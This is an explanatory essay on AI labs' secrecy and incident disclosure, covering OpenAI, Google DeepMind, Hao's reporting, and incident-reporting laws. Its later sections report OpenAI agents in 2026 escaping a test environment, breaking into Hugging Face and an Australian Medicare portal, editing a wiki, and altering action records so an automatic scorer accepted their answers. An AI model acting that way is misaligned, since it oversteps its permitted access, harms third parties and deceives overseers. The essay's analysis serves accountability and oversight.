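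Only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to write reports, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. The index's scores are hard to compare across years because only nine of its 100 questions stayed the same in 2025.

The models in the table are now more than a year old, but secrecy about compute has continued. In December 2026 Our World in Data reported that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database lacked even an estimate of compute, and that many of these were the newest leading models.

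### GPT-4 and two reasons in one sentence

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a 98-page paper that did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. The paper gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" (as quoted on downes.ca), but readers could not tell which reason applied to which item.

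Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune in 2023 that the company's secrecy was mainly due to competition, and that safety would become an important reason as later models grew more capable.

When a lab gives two reasons for secrecy, one test is whether it would still keep the secret if it had only one of them. By Sutskever's account, competition was enough to explain OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, while safety alone might not have been. Mentioning safety made an ordinary trade secret sound more public-spirited than it was.

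That still falls short of concealment, because OpenAI admitted its commercial motive and published a system card for GPT-4 that explained, among other things, how the company detected and punished misuse. Its silence about training data is harder to judge, because a list of sources would help rivals but also writers who suspected that OpenAI had used their work without permission. The index notes that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data, a motive the paper did not mention.

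OpenAI's secrecy had no end date either. In 2025 its o3 model earned no points for basic information about the model or for compute.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

The Financial Times based its April 2025 report about Google DeepMind on accounts from seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

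The word "strategic" suggests that the embargo protects Google rather than the public. It at least ends after six months, so other researchers eventually get the technique. The internal approvals have no time limit, and a paper that several people can block may never come out.

It is harder to say whether Google was also protecting its image. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company held back research in which its own models performed poorly, but also research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that cared only about looking better than its rival would have published the research on OpenAI. Google may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or its reviewers may have been wary of anything controversial.

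DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research, which does not address these cases. A poor score on an ordinary performance test is of almost no use to attackers, so Google would need some other reason to withhold it from customers.

Researchers at the firm Zeki think DeepMind's publication rules may have made it a less attractive place to work. DeepMind used to add roughly 12 senior researchers and engineers for every one who left, and now adds about two, according to Zeki figures in Fortune (2026). The timing fits this explanation, but rivals were also hiring, and a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic.

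### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had warned colleagues that the team was drifting towards advocacy, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. The disputed work included data on jobs that AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

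Safety can hardly explain why OpenAI would withhold estimates of job losses, because nobody can use them to build a weapon. Rivals would gain little from them either. If the reports are true, the most likely motives are to protect the company's image and political interests, unless the research was weak.

OpenAI denied that it was avoiding the subject. After Cunningham left, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but, as "the leading actor" in AI, was also responsible for the outcomes and should build solutions. The company told WIRED that its economists do rigorous work on both the benefits and the disruption AI causes. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* includes both replies.

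Kwon's argument is reasonable advice for a company that has found a problem, but it is a poor reason to delay publication. Governments and universities might find solutions that OpenAI would not, and they can't start until they know about the problem.

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, had already said it had become hard to publish on every topic he considered important, according to eWeek. Before that, Sam Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024). These disputes make the later reports more believable, but they were not about economics.

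A 2026 New York Times report went further, citing anonymous sources who said that Chris Lehane, whom OpenAI had hired to handle its lobbying, had stopped or sidelined several research projects. Saunders's *AI Politics 13* lists the projects' subjects, which included AI's environmental impact, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women, and long-run economic forecasts. Some of the sources may also have spoken to WIRED, so the two reports may not be independent.

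Ending a project early is different from suppressing its results. A company that stops a study before it has findings can truthfully say it is withholding none, as can a lab that never ran a safety test. The company may also have had a good reason to stop, such as poor data or a lack of staff.

OpenAI has since published some unwelcome findings. According to Fortune (2026), it reported in August 2026 no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee, and its figures showed that business use had stopped growing in late 2025. This is evidence against the claim that OpenAI hides all bad economic news. But these findings mainly weaken its sales pitch, whereas the disputed research concerned harm to workers and the public. OpenAI also published them eight months after the WIRED report, when it had more reason to show that it was being open.

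The evidence that OpenAI steered its economists away from awkward subjects is therefore stronger than the evidence that it suppressed finished studies. The company could help settle the matter by publishing a list of the economic projects it has started since 2024, with the date and reason for ending each one it dropped. It would be hard to argue that such a list was dangerous.

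## A worked case: OpenAI's secrecy in 2019 and 2020

People accused OpenAI of secrecy long before the dispute over its economists. In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao described a company that talked about openness but worked in secret. Several internal documents from that period have since become public, so outsiders can now tell why OpenAI kept many of its early secrets.

### The promise and the warning

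According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), when OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. At first it largely did so. In 2016, for example, it gave everyone full access to Gym, a set of tools for training AI by trial and error.

In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He argued that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the email only in 2024, after Musk sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its mission.

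OpenAI gave the public a milder version in its 2018 charter. It wrote that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

The charter did not mention competition as a reason to publish less. In it, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society. A manager could therefore argue that protecting the company's lead served humanity, but the same argument would justify any trade secret as a safety measure. It also fits badly with OpenAI's concern, elsewhere in the charter, about a competitive race that left no time for precautions.

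OpenAI soon had a stronger reason to compete, because publishing a result that helped a competitor could now cost its investors money. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its models, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Microsoft's share of future profits could reach 100 times that sum, but it got no seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI also agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud, and called Microsoft its preferred partner for turning research into products.

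### What Hao reported

For an article in MIT Technology Review, Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office, did nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts, and obtained internal documents. She concluded that competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's commitment to openness, and that the company was obsessed with secrecy and its image. Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* reproduces much of the article's opening.

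Hao's most specific example concerned experiments on scaling, which tested how much a model improves with more data and computing power. She wrote that OpenAI hid the results for roughly six months because it considered them its main competitive advantage. It told employees and interns not to reveal them, and people who left signed non-disclosure agreements.

She also described a secret project to train a single system on images, text and other data. OpenAI announced the project at a company meeting closed to interns. An internal strategy document advised treating machine-learning researchers as an audience to be managed, and antagonising them only on purpose. It said OpenAI needed their support for governments to trust it.

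Many of Hao's sources asked for anonymity "because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation", according to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. Most companies forbid staff to speak to reporters without permission, but fear of retaliation suggests that people expected punishment for honest criticism. The passage does not show how many sources had each reason.

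### Six months of silence about scaling

OpenAI published *Scaling laws for neural language models* on 23 January 2020. The paper reported that a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, fell along a smooth curve called a power law as the model, the dataset or the amount of computing grew. Some of these trends held over a range of more than ten-million-fold.

For a model with plenty of data, the loss was roughly proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore lowered the loss by about 16%, whatever the model's starting size. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion should lower it by about 30%. A company could use the formula to estimate how much a larger model would improve before spending millions of dollars on it.

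The knowledge was commercially valuable. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that higher training compute explains 80–90% of the performance differences between frontier models. Their estimate covers later models, but it suggests that in 2019 OpenAI had found the factor that would matter most for performance.

Preventing misuse cannot explain the silence, because a formula for planning enormous training runs would have helped Google but not a spammer. The risk of setting off a race to build larger models is a better safety argument, but OpenAI was about to build one itself, and it published the paper four months before announcing GPT-3. If OpenAI had waited because it feared a race, it should have been able to say what had made publication safer by January.

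The secret was also partly known outside OpenAI. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had described similar power laws in 2017, and Hao noted that another group had posted a paper with similar results a few months before OpenAI's.

OpenAI's publication date is public, but the six-month delay and the order to keep quiet come from Hao's reporting. The delay alone would prove little, since researchers can easily spend six months checking and writing up results. The order is stronger evidence of deliberate secrecy, because a team that is merely slow to finish a paper has no need to tell its interns to keep quiet.

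If Hao's account is right, OpenAI was keeping a trade secret. The results were good news for the company, so it was not hiding a failure. But without the secrecy, governments and outside researchers could have learned six months earlier that much stronger models might require little more than money.

### How OpenAI's leaders and Elon Musk responded

Hao's 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, describes an email that Sam Altman sent to OpenAI's staff after her article appeared. He wrote that the article was bad for the company, though not catastrophic, and accepted that Hao had identified a real gap between OpenAI's reputation and how the company worked. He proposed to close the gap by adjusting OpenAI's public messaging. He defended the company's greater confidentiality as a sensible adaptation and suggested presenting its planned API, an online service through which customers would use its models,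 as a form of openness.

Altman was most worried that somebody had leaked internal documents, and he told staff that an investigation had begun. Hao says OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years.

The email comes from the same journalist as the original accusations, so it does not independently confirm them. But it is a document rather than a source's recollection, and in it Altman defended the secrecy instead of denying it. The search for the leaker makes her sources' fear look reasonable, but it began after they had spoken to her, so it cannot have caused that fear. And most companies would investigate such a leak.

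Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, responded publicly to the article. According to *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* in Inverse, he wrote that OpenAI should be more open, that he had little insight into the company, and that his confidence in its research director, Dario Amodei, "for safety is not high". He also called for regulation of every organisation developing advanced AI, including his own company, Tesla.

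Musk's criticism adds little evidence about what OpenAI was hiding, because he admitted he could no longer see inside the company. He had also agreed in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open. His own AI company, xAI, tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index.

### GPT-3 and the end of releasing weights

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper on 28 May 2020. Unlike with GPT-2, it never released the weights. Approved applicants could use the model through OpenAI's API from 11 June, and the company began charging for it that autumn.

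OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the weights. Sales would pay for its research, including its work on safety. The model was so large that few organisations could run it, so an online service would help smaller ones. And if somebody misused the model, OpenAI could cut off their access, which would be impossible if they had their own copy.

The point about size was true. The weights took up 350 gigabytes, so just holding them in memory would have taken 11 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, then a large amount for one card. The model's size was a reason to offer an API, but it does not explain why OpenAI did not release the weights as well.

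The argument about misuse is better. GPT-3's API was an early example of structured access, and it let OpenAI intervene when people misused the model. In 2021, OpenAI's monitoring showed that some players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and OpenAI told the developer to act.

OpenAI had little evidence in 2020 that serious attackers wanted a model like GPT-3. As with GPT-2, its researchers had found talk of misuse online but no successful attempt. Professional threat analysts told them that well-funded groups might not think language models were worth much investment, since nobody had shown that the models were better than existing ways of producing text. Some caution made sense because GPT-3 wrote better than the models those groups had seen, but OpenAI's concern rested mostly on predictions of misuse.

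In the remarks that Fortune reported, Sutskever acknowledged that competition mattered more than safety in the secrecy about GPT-4. The same was probably true of GPT-3, which was much weaker. The comparison is imperfect, because he was defending silence about how OpenAI had built GPT-4. With GPT-3, OpenAI also withheld the weights, and releasing weights carries a greater risk of misuse than explaining how a model was built.

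In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft could access the underlying model and build it into its own products. Musk called this "the opposite of open".

Sharing the model with one large company is consistent with a fear of misuse, since Microsoft was unlikely to use it for spam and could afford good security. The exclusive licence, which protected Microsoft's investment, is harder to justify on those grounds. If OpenAI's only concern had been misuse, it could have offered the same terms to any organisation with equally good security, including a university or a national laboratory.

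OpenAI was still far more open about GPT-3 than it later was about GPT-4. It published the model's size, its design, the computing power used in training and a long discussion of bias and misuse. It also named most of the training data, but did not identify two collections of books from the internet, which it called Books1 and Books2. Together they supplied about 16% of the text used in training.

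Outsiders could also use the API to find problems. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) reports that GPT-3 continued the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" with something violent in 66 of 100 attempts. A company trying to hide its model's faults would not have allowed that test. But OpenAI chose who got access, and outsiders could not look inside the model to find where the bias came from.

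Withholding GPT-3's weights delayed copies for longer than withholding GPT-2's had. Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to publish his GPT-2 copy, helped found the volunteer group EleutherAI in 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. By early 2022 its largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Large companies did better. *Scaling hypothesis revisited* notes that several organisations built their own versions and that Facebook was releasing one. That release came in May 2022, almost two years after OpenAI's paper. The companies that could build their own models were OpenAI's competitors, so the restriction held them back less than it held back small groups.

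### Sorting the secrets by motive

| What OpenAI withheld | Who lacked it | Likely motive | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaling results, for about six months | Rivals, outside researchers, governments and the public | Trade secret | Hao's account of the order to staff; the results were no use to criminals |
| The project on images and text | The public and OpenAI's own interns | Trade secret | Rivals could have copied the plan, and interns often move to other labs |
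| GPT-3's weights | Everyone except OpenAI and later Microsoft | Mostly commercial, partly to prevent misuse | OpenAI gave both reasons; the exclusive licence fits only the commercial one |
| The contents of Books1 and Books2 | Authors and researchers | Unclear, perhaps legal exposure | OpenAI identified its other main sources of text |
| What staff thought of the company | Journalists and the public | Image, along with ordinary confidentiality | The ban on speaking to the press, the non-disclosure agreements and the strategy document |

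Silencing staff comes closest to concealment. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of Hao's findings, reports that OpenAI made employees sign non-disclosure agreements about some projects and forbade them to talk to the press. Such rules can protect trade secrets, but they also stop people from describing problems that involve no trade secrets. An employee who thought OpenAI was drifting from its charter could hardly have said so publicly without breaking these rules. OpenAI's treatment of departing employees later became a much larger dispute.

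The secrecy about the books also deserves suspicion, because the people with the strongest interest in knowing which books OpenAI used were the writers of those books. OpenAI may have wanted to keep a useful source of text from its rivals, but that doesn't easily explain why it kept only the books secret when it disclosed that it had used Wikipedia and a filtered copy of much of the web.

### The case for OpenAI

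Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and a past critic of OpenAI, thought Hao's article read like a hit piece "without an actual hit". He had a point, because Hao described a secretive culture but did not find that OpenAI had covered up an accident or hidden a safety test. Some of what she found, such as guarding a promising research project, would be normal at any technology company.

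Others in the same forum discussion replied that the tone was harsher than the content but the main criticisms were fair. One commenter pointed out that the name OpenAI leads people to expect openness, and that most of them will never read the charter. That seems to explain the public's disappointment, though a misleading name is less serious than a hidden danger.

OpenAI's rivals were often closed too. In January 2020 Google announced a chatbot called Meena and withheld it, citing safety and bias. A month later Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters and offered it only to a small group of academics. But Google had released the weights of T5, a model seven times the size of GPT-2, in October 2019. None of these rivals had put "open" in its name or made the promises of openness that OpenAI had.

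The anonymous sources weaken Hao's account because readers cannot tell how many people confirmed each claim or how close they were to the events. Her nearly three dozen interviews included friends of the company and outside experts, who could not have known what managers told the interns. But when a company forbids its staff to speak to the press, reporters can hardly avoid using anonymous sources, so the company cannot reasonably expect others to dismiss those sources for being anonymous.

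OpenAI's best defence is that it had announced in its 2018 charter that it would publish less because of safety and security concerns. This justifies withholding GPT-3's weights fairly well, since the company could point to a real, if uncertain, risk of misuse. It does not justify withholding the scaling results, which by Hao's account OpenAI kept secret to stay ahead of its competitors.

### What an outside auditor could have settled

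An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could have resolved several of these disputes in a few weeks. Dated records of the scaling experiments would have shown when the main results were ready. If they were ready in November 2019, the delay was ordinary writing time. If they were ready in July, and managers had written that rivals must not find out, Hao's account was correct. The auditor could also have checked whether Microsoft saw the results before it invested.

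For GPT-3, the auditor could have asked to see any assessment of the harm that releasing the weights might do, and checked whether OpenAI wrote it before or after deciding to sell access. Records of the negotiations with Microsoft would have shown who asked for exclusivity and whether anybody gave a safety reason for it. The auditor could also have checked a list of the titles in Books1 and Books2 for copyrighted books, although a court would still have had to decide whether using them was lawful.

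The fear of retaliation was probably the easiest thing to check. An auditor could have read the non-disclosure agreements to see whether they allowed staff to report dangers to a regulator, interviewed every employee in confidence, and published the number who were afraid to speak. Readers would then have known whether Hao had found a few unhappy people or a company-wide problem.

No audit could have determined whether OpenAI was right to protect its lead, because that depends on whether the company would have used the lead more responsibly than its rivals. But all the other checks were possible without revealing any results to competitors. In April 2020, two months after Hao's article, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al.), which several OpenAI employees co-wrote, recommended that a task force study how to conduct and fund third-party audits of AI systems.

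## Checking what a lab reports about its own failures

When a lab reports an accident late, it may have been slow to notice it or slow to admit it. Better monitoring would help with the first problem but not the second. Outsiders can often tell which happened by putting a few dates in order, even without an auditor's access.

Four dates help outsiders judge how promptly a lab disclosed a failure: when it happened, when anyone at the lab first saw a sign of it, when someone there understood what it was, and when the lab told the people affected. The time between the last two is how long the lab knew about the failure without telling them. The date of the first sign shows whether the lab could have known sooner. The date the public found out is less useful, because a lab can have a good reason to tell the victims first.

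Labs supply most of these dates, so it is worth looking for records they don't control, such as a victim's server logs or emails released by a government. OpenAI's 2026 accidents left several.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, though one team saw warning signs in late May | 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, and 21 July from OpenAI that its agents had done it |
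| Edits to a German-language wiki | From mid-May | Some weeks before September | Unclear | Early September, from outside researchers |
| Break-in at an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Unclear | Mid-October, from OpenAI |

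### Hugging Face: slow to notice

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using fewer safeguards than in its public products. AI agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its staff found the agents' activity after a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the breach on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

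By these dates, OpenAI went nine days without knowing about the incident and disclosed it one day after finding out. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two other critics of the company, Koch (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The order of events is right, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding anything on 16 July.

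There is some evidence that OpenAI did not know on 17 July that it was responsible for the breach. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Asking would have been foolish if OpenAI had known it was responsible, because Hugging Face was probably searching its records for the intruder. But the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew on 20 July comes mainly from OpenAI. It asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to investigate only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, so their work cannot confirm what the staff knew a week later.

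The more serious criticism concerns late May, about seven weeks before the alert. OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules at that time. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the service and let the hacking tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

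Some people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but the people who could have stopped the tests had not put them together. This is common in large organisations, and it means that "we did not know" can mislead. The statement can be true of a lab's security chief even when one of its engineers has known for weeks.

A lab can also have nothing to disclose because it chose not to monitor its models or run safety tests. OpenAI had software that checked the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring when models of this strength use software tools in training or tests.

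### The German wiki: a decision not to tell

In early September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site about coding. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* names the researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, starting in mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Reuters reported that OpenAI had learned of the takeover weeks earlier and kept quiet while it faced criticism over Hugging Face.

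OpenAI replied that it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already shared, and pointed to three earlier publications that described agents using the internet in unintended ways. It also said it had long treated misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, as a research question to discuss in papers and system cards. No one, including OpenAI, had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour when it did not look like an ordinary security incident.

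The reply has some merit. A lab that runs billions of tests cannot publish every odd result, and readers of those three publications would not have learned of a wholly new kind of behaviour from the wiki. But they would not have known that the behaviour had occurred thousands of times on somebody else's website. Even if similarity is a reason to leave an example out of a research paper, it is a poor reason not to tell the site's owner.

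The lack of a standard doesn't fully explain OpenAI's silence, because OpenAI was also free to publish. It chose to stay silent at a time when another embarrassing story would have hurt. It may have wanted to protect its image, or its team may have been overworked and had larger problems. If staff wrote in August that the wiki should be kept quiet because of the press, this was concealment, but if they filed it as another example of known behaviour, it was a bad disclosure policy. An outsider would need access to the messages to tell which.

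### The Medicare portal: slow to notice, then slow to tell

On 18 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. Documents that the Australian government released to parliament in November help show how much of that delay came after OpenAI had a record of the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in California. It reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, at least 29 days before the company told the government.

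OpenAI was therefore unaware of the break-in for up to 55 days, or about two-thirds of the delay. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency responsible. The first period is easier to excuse, because OpenAI found the break-in only by reviewing billions of old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained the other 29 days by saying it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

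OpenAI added to the delay by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but a company whose model has broken into a government system can be expected to phone the agency.

Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for all 97 days between the break-in and the announcement, because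 its email had been in a government inbox for the last 13.

OpenAI's treatment of Hugging Face makes the 29-day delay in telling Services Australia look worse. In July it told Hugging Face within a day, even though its full investigation took another five weeks, so it was clearly able to give a preliminary warning. The most obvious difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the breach, while Services Australia didn't know it had been attacked and depended on OpenAI to tell it. A less suspicious explanation for the delay is that by August OpenAI's staff were working through a long list of old incidents that included Services Australia.

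### The 19 published cases

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for publishing cases of misalignment, starting with six. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and notes that a voluntary system still lets OpenAI keep a case to itself.

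By 16 October the list had grown to 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the earliest dated from January, the latest from 6 October, and most from May or June. The four most recently disclosed incidents all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four as critical.

The list has more cases from early summer than from later months partly because of where OpenAI looked, though its models may also have behaved unusually badly then. After July, OpenAI searched its old records, cut models off from the live internet during training and tests, and extended its monitoring. The smaller number of recent cases could mean that these measures worked, or that the search has not yet covered the autumn.

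The list also doesn't show how many organisations were affected, because one case can affect many and some of the published cases happened entirely inside OpenAI. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Readers could compare the list with that total if OpenAI published how many of the notices each case accounts for.

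Koch also lists incidents involving the websites of US government agencies, which The New York Times reported on 25 September. The list gives only the date of the news report, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI was slow to notice these incidents or slow to disclose them. The same article cites a member of Congress who said that OpenAI had refused to tell lawmakers about other incidents when they asked. If that is accurate, it is more troubling than a late blog post, because Congress can receive confidential information without publishing it. Sam Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

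Outsiders can roughly estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Suppose a lab finds 20 incidents and outsiders find six, including four that the lab had already recorded. The lab had then found two-thirds of the outsiders' incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 30. The lab and the outsiders together found 22, so about eight remain unknown.

Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It works less well here because outsiders mostly find incidents that leave traces on the public internet, and a lab may be better or worse at finding those than other incidents. The method also requires the lab to say honestly whether it already knew about each incident an outsider reports. According to the available accounts, OpenAI knew about the wiki incident but not the Hugging Face one.

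### When a lab has good reason to wait

The best argument for delay is that an incident report can reveal an unrepaired flaw. If OpenAI had described the Medicare break-in on its website on 12 August, others could have tried the same thing. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, therefore keeps first reports private and usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing.

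This supports delaying disclosure to the public but not to the victim, because Services Australia could not fix a flaw it didn't know about. Its security staff could have acted in August. After reading the email, they took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw, and they began strengthening the system before they had confirmed it.

OpenAI has good reasons to want to finish investigating first, since a flood of half-checked warnings wastes defenders' time and early accounts are often wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people believed one or two agents took part in the attack before METR counted about 700. But a short first notice needs only the name of the system, the time of the break-in and a telephone number. The lab can give the number of agents and correct other details later.

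A lab may also keep secret how the agents escaped, as it would any dangerous method, but that doesn't justify hiding the escape itself, which model was involved or whom it affected.

### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union each have a law that requires large AI developers to report some incidents. The European reporting deadlines come from a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI has signed the code.

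| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
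| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger an authority such as the police | The state, which is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What developers may remove from published documents | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break the law | Much the same | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
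| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three laws also require developers to write down how they manage severe risks, and to publish at least a summary in some circumstances. In California, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish and explain any important change within 30 days. The state also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties matter here because a lab's framework has to explain how the lab will identify and respond to incidents.

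The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that incident reports under the European code, like those in California, go to officials and not to the public. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised totals, so people may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

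None of the three laws requires a lab to tell an organisation that the lab's model broke into its computers. Data breach laws may require this in some cases, but they mostly concern stolen personal information, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent in the Medicare portal had read any.

The penalties also vary more than they appear to in the table. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. A company might be willing to pay $1 million to keep a sufficiently embarrassing incident secret, although a lawsuit by the state would probably make the incident public anyway.

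### Whether OpenAI had to report the 2026 incidents

Three of the four parts of California's definition of a critical safety incident require actual harm. Stolen or altered weights and loss of control over a model count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Another part covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. None of OpenAI's known incidents in 2026 comes close to meeting any of these three.

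The fourth part applies even if no one is injured. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face incident may well meet this definition. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had altered records of their actions so that the test's automatic scorer would accept their answers. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to bring out deception. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were deceiving a scoring program, which is not obviously a control or a monitor. They could also dispute whether the incident showed a higher catastrophic risk, but OpenAI has made that difficult by calling the incident a "warning shot" and writing that its models' abilities could now allow "real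 loss of control".

If the incident qualified, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after it linked its agents to the breach. The public cannot check whether it did, because the report would be confidential. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not said how much computing it used to train the internal research model that led the attack. That model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't establish whether it exceeded the threshold.

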